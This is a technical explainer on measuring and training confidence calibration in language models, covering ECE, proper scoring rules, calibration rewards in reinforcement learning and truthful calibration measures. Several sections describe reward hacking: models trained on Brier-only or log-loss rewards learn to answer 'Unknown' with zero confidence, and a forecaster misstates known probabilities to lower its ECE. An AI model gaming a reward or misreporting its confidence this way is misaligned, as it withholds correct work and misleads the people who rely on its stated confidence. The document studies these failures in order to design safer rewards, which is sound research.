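| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Log loss | Log loss, recalibrated | Brier skill, recalibrated | Error in most confident half |
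|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.405 | 0.367 | 0.58 | 12% |
| Model B | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.04 | 40% |
| Easy-and-hard classifier | 88% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.63 | 1% |
| The same with constant confidence | 88% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.58 | 12% |
| Base-rate predictor | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |

ECE is zero in four of the five rows, so it can't distinguish those four. Accuracy separates B and the base-rate predictor from the rest, but distinguishing the easy-and-hard classifier from its constant-confidence version requires one of the last four columns.

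When a paper reports only accuracy and ECE, the direction each moved suggests what to check next. If accuracy is unchanged and ECE falls, the cause could be ordinary recalibration or the constant-confidence trick, and a proper score will usually show which.

| Accuracy | ECE | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | The model has probably improved. | Error at partial coverage, since label smoothing can improve both figures and still weaken the ranking. |
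| Up | Up | The model may have learned more and become overconfident, as after instruction tuning. | Log loss after recalibration. If it has improved, keep the new model and recalibrate it. |
| Down | Down | Underfitting, strong regularization or too much noise may have lowered confidence faster than accuracy. | Whether the old model, once recalibrated, beats the new one, and whether training error has risen too. |
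| Down | Up | The change has probably done harm, or the test data have shifted. | Mean confidence, to see whether the model is now overconfident or underconfident, and results on the original test data. |

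## When calibration becomes a training reward

If developers use a misleading score as a training reward, it shapes the model's answers as well as misleading the people who read it. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, a program assigns each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Here the model states an answer and a confidence q, and the reward depends on q and on whether the answer is right.

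### The deliberate wrong answer

Let c be the chance that the answer is right. If the reward is a Brier penalty alone, minus the squared difference between q and the outcome, its expected value is

−[c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q²] = −(q − c)² − c(1 − c).

For a given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, q = c, which gives −c(1 − c). But the model also chooses the answer, which determines c. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the highest reward possible. On open-ended questions, the model can always give such an answer, for instance "Unknown".

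Adding 1 for a right answer changes the expected reward to c − c(1 − c) = c². This rises with c, so the answer most likely to be right earns the highest expected reward. The same bonus does not fix a log penalty, where the expected reward becomes c + c ln c + (1 − c) ln(1 − c). For the 60% answer this is about −0.07, so the deliberate error, with a reward of 0, again scores higher.

| Chance of being right, stated honestly | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
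|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chidambaram and Ge construct a classifier with the same loophole. It is always wrong, but its Brier score for the top answer is near-perfect because its confidence is very low. The full Brier score reveals the problem because it includes the probability of the true class. A language model answering an open question gives no probabilities for the answers it didn't choose, so the correctness bonus has to keep low-confidence wrong answers from scoring well.

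### Which penalties are safe

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prove two properties of the correctness-plus-Brier reward. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the confidence q equals the chance that the answer is right. When confidences are set this way, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

Their proof also shows which other penalties would work. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating q when the answer is right, S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong, and λ the bonus for a right answer. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with c at the rate

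λ − S(c, 1) + S(c, 0).

The reward never falls as c rises if S(c, 1) − S(c, 0) is at most λ for every c. For the Brier penalty, this difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log penalty, it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to bonuses that vary with q. Its conditions include an easy check on any proper reward. At a confidence near zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. With correctness plus Brier, both earn 0. With a doubled Brier penalty, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the reward fails the check.

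Their results also connect this reward to the earlier game in which a user abstains when confidence is too low. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which answering beats abstaining. If we draw t at random with density 2(1 − t), the user's average score is 1 − (1 − q)² when the answer is right and −q² when it is wrong, which is the correctness-plus-Brier reward. Maximizing this reward therefore makes the model useful to a user whose threshold isn't known in advance, with more weight on low thresholds.

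### Deliberate errors in practice

Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with each reward on several datasets. The table shows its accuracy on new questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs. The modified version removes some paragraphs at random, so some questions lack the necessary evidence.

| Reward | Big-Math, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
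|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

Training on the Brier score alone or log loss alone destroyed accuracy completely. By the end of training, a model with an unsafe reward might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On the modified HotpotQA questions, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because under this penalty a deliberate error increases the expected reward only if the best available answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. For a reward that combines correctness with log loss, the limit is about 65%.

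The theory doesn't predict when a model will find the loophole. The doubled Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on hard Big-Math problems, even though accuracy there was only 32%. A log penalty can also be safe in practice if it is small enough. Tan and colleagues divided it by ln 202, about 5.3, which removes the incentive for any answer with more than a 1 in 203 chance of being right. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

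### The first results for the combined reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then a confidence between 0 and 1. For one run, they used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer each. For another, they used 15,000 math problems with numerical answers.

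They compared RLCR with a model trained only for correctness, and with that same model paired with a second seven-billion-parameter model that predicts whether each answer is right. The Brier scores below measure how far confidence is from correctness.

| Training and test questions | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
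| HotpotQA, same task | With second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| HotpotQA, same task | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Math, same task | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Math, same task | With second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
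| Math, same task | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

On the tasks used for training, RLCR cut ECE sharply and lost less than one point of accuracy. Most of that gain came from removing overconfidence. On HotpotQA, giving every RLCR answer a confidence of 0.621, which equals its accuracy, would produce a Brier score of 0.235 (lower is better). RLCR's varied confidences produced 0.21. On math, RLCR matched the second model's ECE but was clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

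Choosing a model by ECE can mean choosing a less accurate one, as a variant of the math run shows. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On five test sets outside mathematics, this version had the lowest ECE, 0.18, compared with 0.25 for plain RLCR and 0.49 for correctness-only training. But its accuracy was 43.8%, below plain RLCR (50.9%), correctness-only training (52.5%) and even the untrained base model (47.8%). Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew, so the calibration reward may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

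### Does the combined reward cost accuracy?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding calibration lowers accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition-style mathematics. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 competition, RLCR cut ECE from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, a loss of about two problems. Averaged over five math sets, RLCR reached 56.5%, against 57.4% for a correctness-trained model that also had to state a confidence and 60.4% for one that didn't. Much of the gap therefore appeared without any calibration reward. The code results are stronger evidence that the reward lowers accuracy, because RLCR was less accurate than correctness-only training on all three benchmarks, by 5.3, 3.0 and 1.3 points.

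Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training changes a model's weights. If right answers tend to have higher confidence, a change that favors right answers also raises average confidence. An overconfident model needs lower confidence, so the two goals conflict. Their calculation leaves out that getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Even where the conflict is real, it affects how training proceeds and doesn't contradict the theorem about which outputs receive the highest reward.

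The shape of c² may also contribute. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.05 in both cases. The combined reward therefore provides little incentive to improve on very hard questions.

To fix this, Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the confidence separately, applying each reward only to its own part of the text. The answer's reward then doesn't depend on how easy it is to calibrate, which removes the incentive for deliberate errors. This method reached 60.8% accuracy on the five math sets with an ECE of 0.128, better than RLCR on both measures.

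Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with the same base model and found no loss of accuracy. On eight math datasets, RLCR had an accuracy of 65.3% and an ECE of 0.145, compared with 64.2% and 0.315 for correctness-only training. On eight datasets outside mathematics, RLCR's accuracy was 44.0%, compared with 43.9%. Accuracy can therefore fall in a particular training run, but the reward doesn't make this inevitable.

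### Calibrated on average, stuck on a few numbers

Ranking is the more persistent weakness. During Wang and colleagues' RLCR training, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's AUROC on the test sets was still higher than the base model's. The model kept using a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math set than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

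Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences that a model produces. If a model states 0.95 in 99% of cases, it rarely states 0.6, so training has few chances to reinforce 0.6 where it would earn a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the push away from such a dominant value shrinks in proportion to how often the model states any other value.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme example in which a run with an RLCR-style reward on a 14-billion-parameter model left mean confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 steps. Accuracy varied between 69% and 81% from one stretch of training to the next, and ECE moved between 0.22 and 0.12 only because accuracy changed. The researchers had tuned the run only lightly, so it doesn't show that the reward can't work on this model.

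The incentive to separate easy questions from hard ones can also be weak. The earlier classifier is right on 99% of easy items and 77% of hard ones. If it reports those rates as its confidences, its average combined reward is 0.787. That is only 0.012 higher, before rounding, than the 0.774 it would get by reporting 0.88 on every item.

Wang and colleagues add a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, with training examples spread evenly over many confidence values. When followed by RLCR, this stage lowered ECE on the math sets from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised both AUROC and accuracy. Without reinforcement learning, it lowered ECE outside mathematics from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612, so the better-calibrated confidences would have been less helpful to a user trying to spot mistakes.

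In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) measured how many questions a model could answer if at most 5% of the accepted answers could be wrong. On math, coverage was 0.8% with RLCR and 42.4% with their own method, CARE, although both had an overall accuracy of 73.1%. This measure heavily penalizes models that repeat a few confidence values. If 60% of the answers share the highest confidence and 6% of those are wrong, no threshold meets the limit and coverage is zero. The average error rate over all levels of coverage fell less, but still substantially, from 19.3% with RLCR to 12.5% with CARE.

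CARE pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the thresholds that would meet several error limits. A right answer earns a reward for being above a threshold, and a wrong one for being below it. CARE also needs additional rewards that encourage varied confidences, because for a fixed threshold the main reward favors a confidence of 1 for any answer more likely to be right than wrong. The main reward doesn't tie a stated confidence of 0.8 to an 80% success rate, so CARE's confidences would need recalibration to be read as probabilities. Outside mathematics, the math-trained CARE model was three points less accurate than RLCR.

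### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasting theory explains why calibration alone is a weak target. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) recounts a result that Foster and Vohra published in 1998, which shows that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the outcomes, without knowing anything about the process that produces them.

The guarantee holds even against an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing all the earlier forecasts. A fixed forecasting rule would fail, because the opponent could work out the next forecast and make it rain if that forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 0.5 away from the observed frequency. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing partly at random, for instance between two nearby probabilities, so the opponent can't know which one it will pick. The guaranteed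 average error shrinks with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so a thousand times as many forecasts reduce it by a factor of ten.

"Calibeating" sets a stricter standard, requiring a new forecaster to achieve a Brier score no worse than a reference forecaster's refinement error. The new forecaster must therefore gain calibration without losing the reference's expertise. One simple look-up procedure applies DeGroot and Fienberg's track-record correction as the forecasts come in, using only the outcomes so far. In the long run it matches the recalibrated model A, but it can't improve on model B because it adds no expertise.

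Foster and Hart show that a calibration guarantee under the Brier score also holds under every bounded proper score, but a calibeating guarantee may not. In their counterexample, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and one matches the other's expertise under the Brier score but not under a different proper score. The simple look-up procedure avoids this problem for all proper scores that change smoothly enough with the forecast.

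### When honesty costs a forecaster points

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may get a better calibration score by misreporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with outcomes in blocks of three. The first outcome in each block is a fair coin flip, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster states 0.5, 0 and 1.

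Suppose there are 100 blocks and the coin comes up 1 in 55 of them. The honest forecaster's 0 and 1 forecasts are perfect, but the outcomes after a forecast of 0.5 are 1 in 55% of cases. The ECE is 100/300 × 0.05, or about 0.017. A strategic forecaster can avoid even this small error:

1. State 0.5 for the coin flip.
2. If the coin came up 1, state 0.5 again for the second outcome, which is certain to be 0, and then 1 for the third.
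3. If the coin came up 0, state 0 for the second outcome and 0.5 for the third, which is certain to be 1.

Each block now has two outcomes forecast at 0.5, one of which is 0 and the other 1. Exactly half of these outcomes are 1, so ECE is zero. The forecaster achieved this by assigning 0.5 to one outcome per block that it could have predicted with certainty.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
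| Honest, knows the pattern | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| Strategic, knows the pattern | 0 | 0.167 |
| States 0.5 every time | 0.017 | 0.250 |

Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure truthful if stating the true probabilities gives at least approximately the best expected score. ECE, the smooth calibration error and several other measures all fail on this example. Proper scores are truthful, but they don't measure calibration alone, since even stating the true probability of a fair coin flip gives an expected Brier score of 0.25.

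The solution is to include each outcome with a 50% chance and compute the smooth calibration error on only those included. A strategic forecaster then can't tell which past imbalance to offset. The expected error of honest forecasting is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no measure of sequential forecasts can be exactly truthful if it must also separate calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose a measure ignores the order of the forecasts, and ten coin flips are followed by ten outcomes that are certain to be 1. If all ten flips come up 0, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, the honest forecasts of 0.5 for the flips and 1 for the rest look badly miscalibrated, while forecasting 0.5 throughout would look perfectly calibrated. Gokul and colleagues come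 extremely close to exact truthfulness by subtracting an allowance for chance errors and adding a small multiple of the squared error. Exactly truthful measures do exist for forecasts made all at once.

A truthful calibration measure gives forecasters no reason to hide what they know, but it need not reward them for knowing more. For example, a measure that gives everyone a score of zero is perfectly truthful. In the table, the forecaster who states 0.5 every time has the same ECE as the honest expert, and both are stating the best probabilities they can from what they know. Their Brier scores differ by a factor of three. Gokul and colleagues' squared-error term favors the expert, but its weight shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows.
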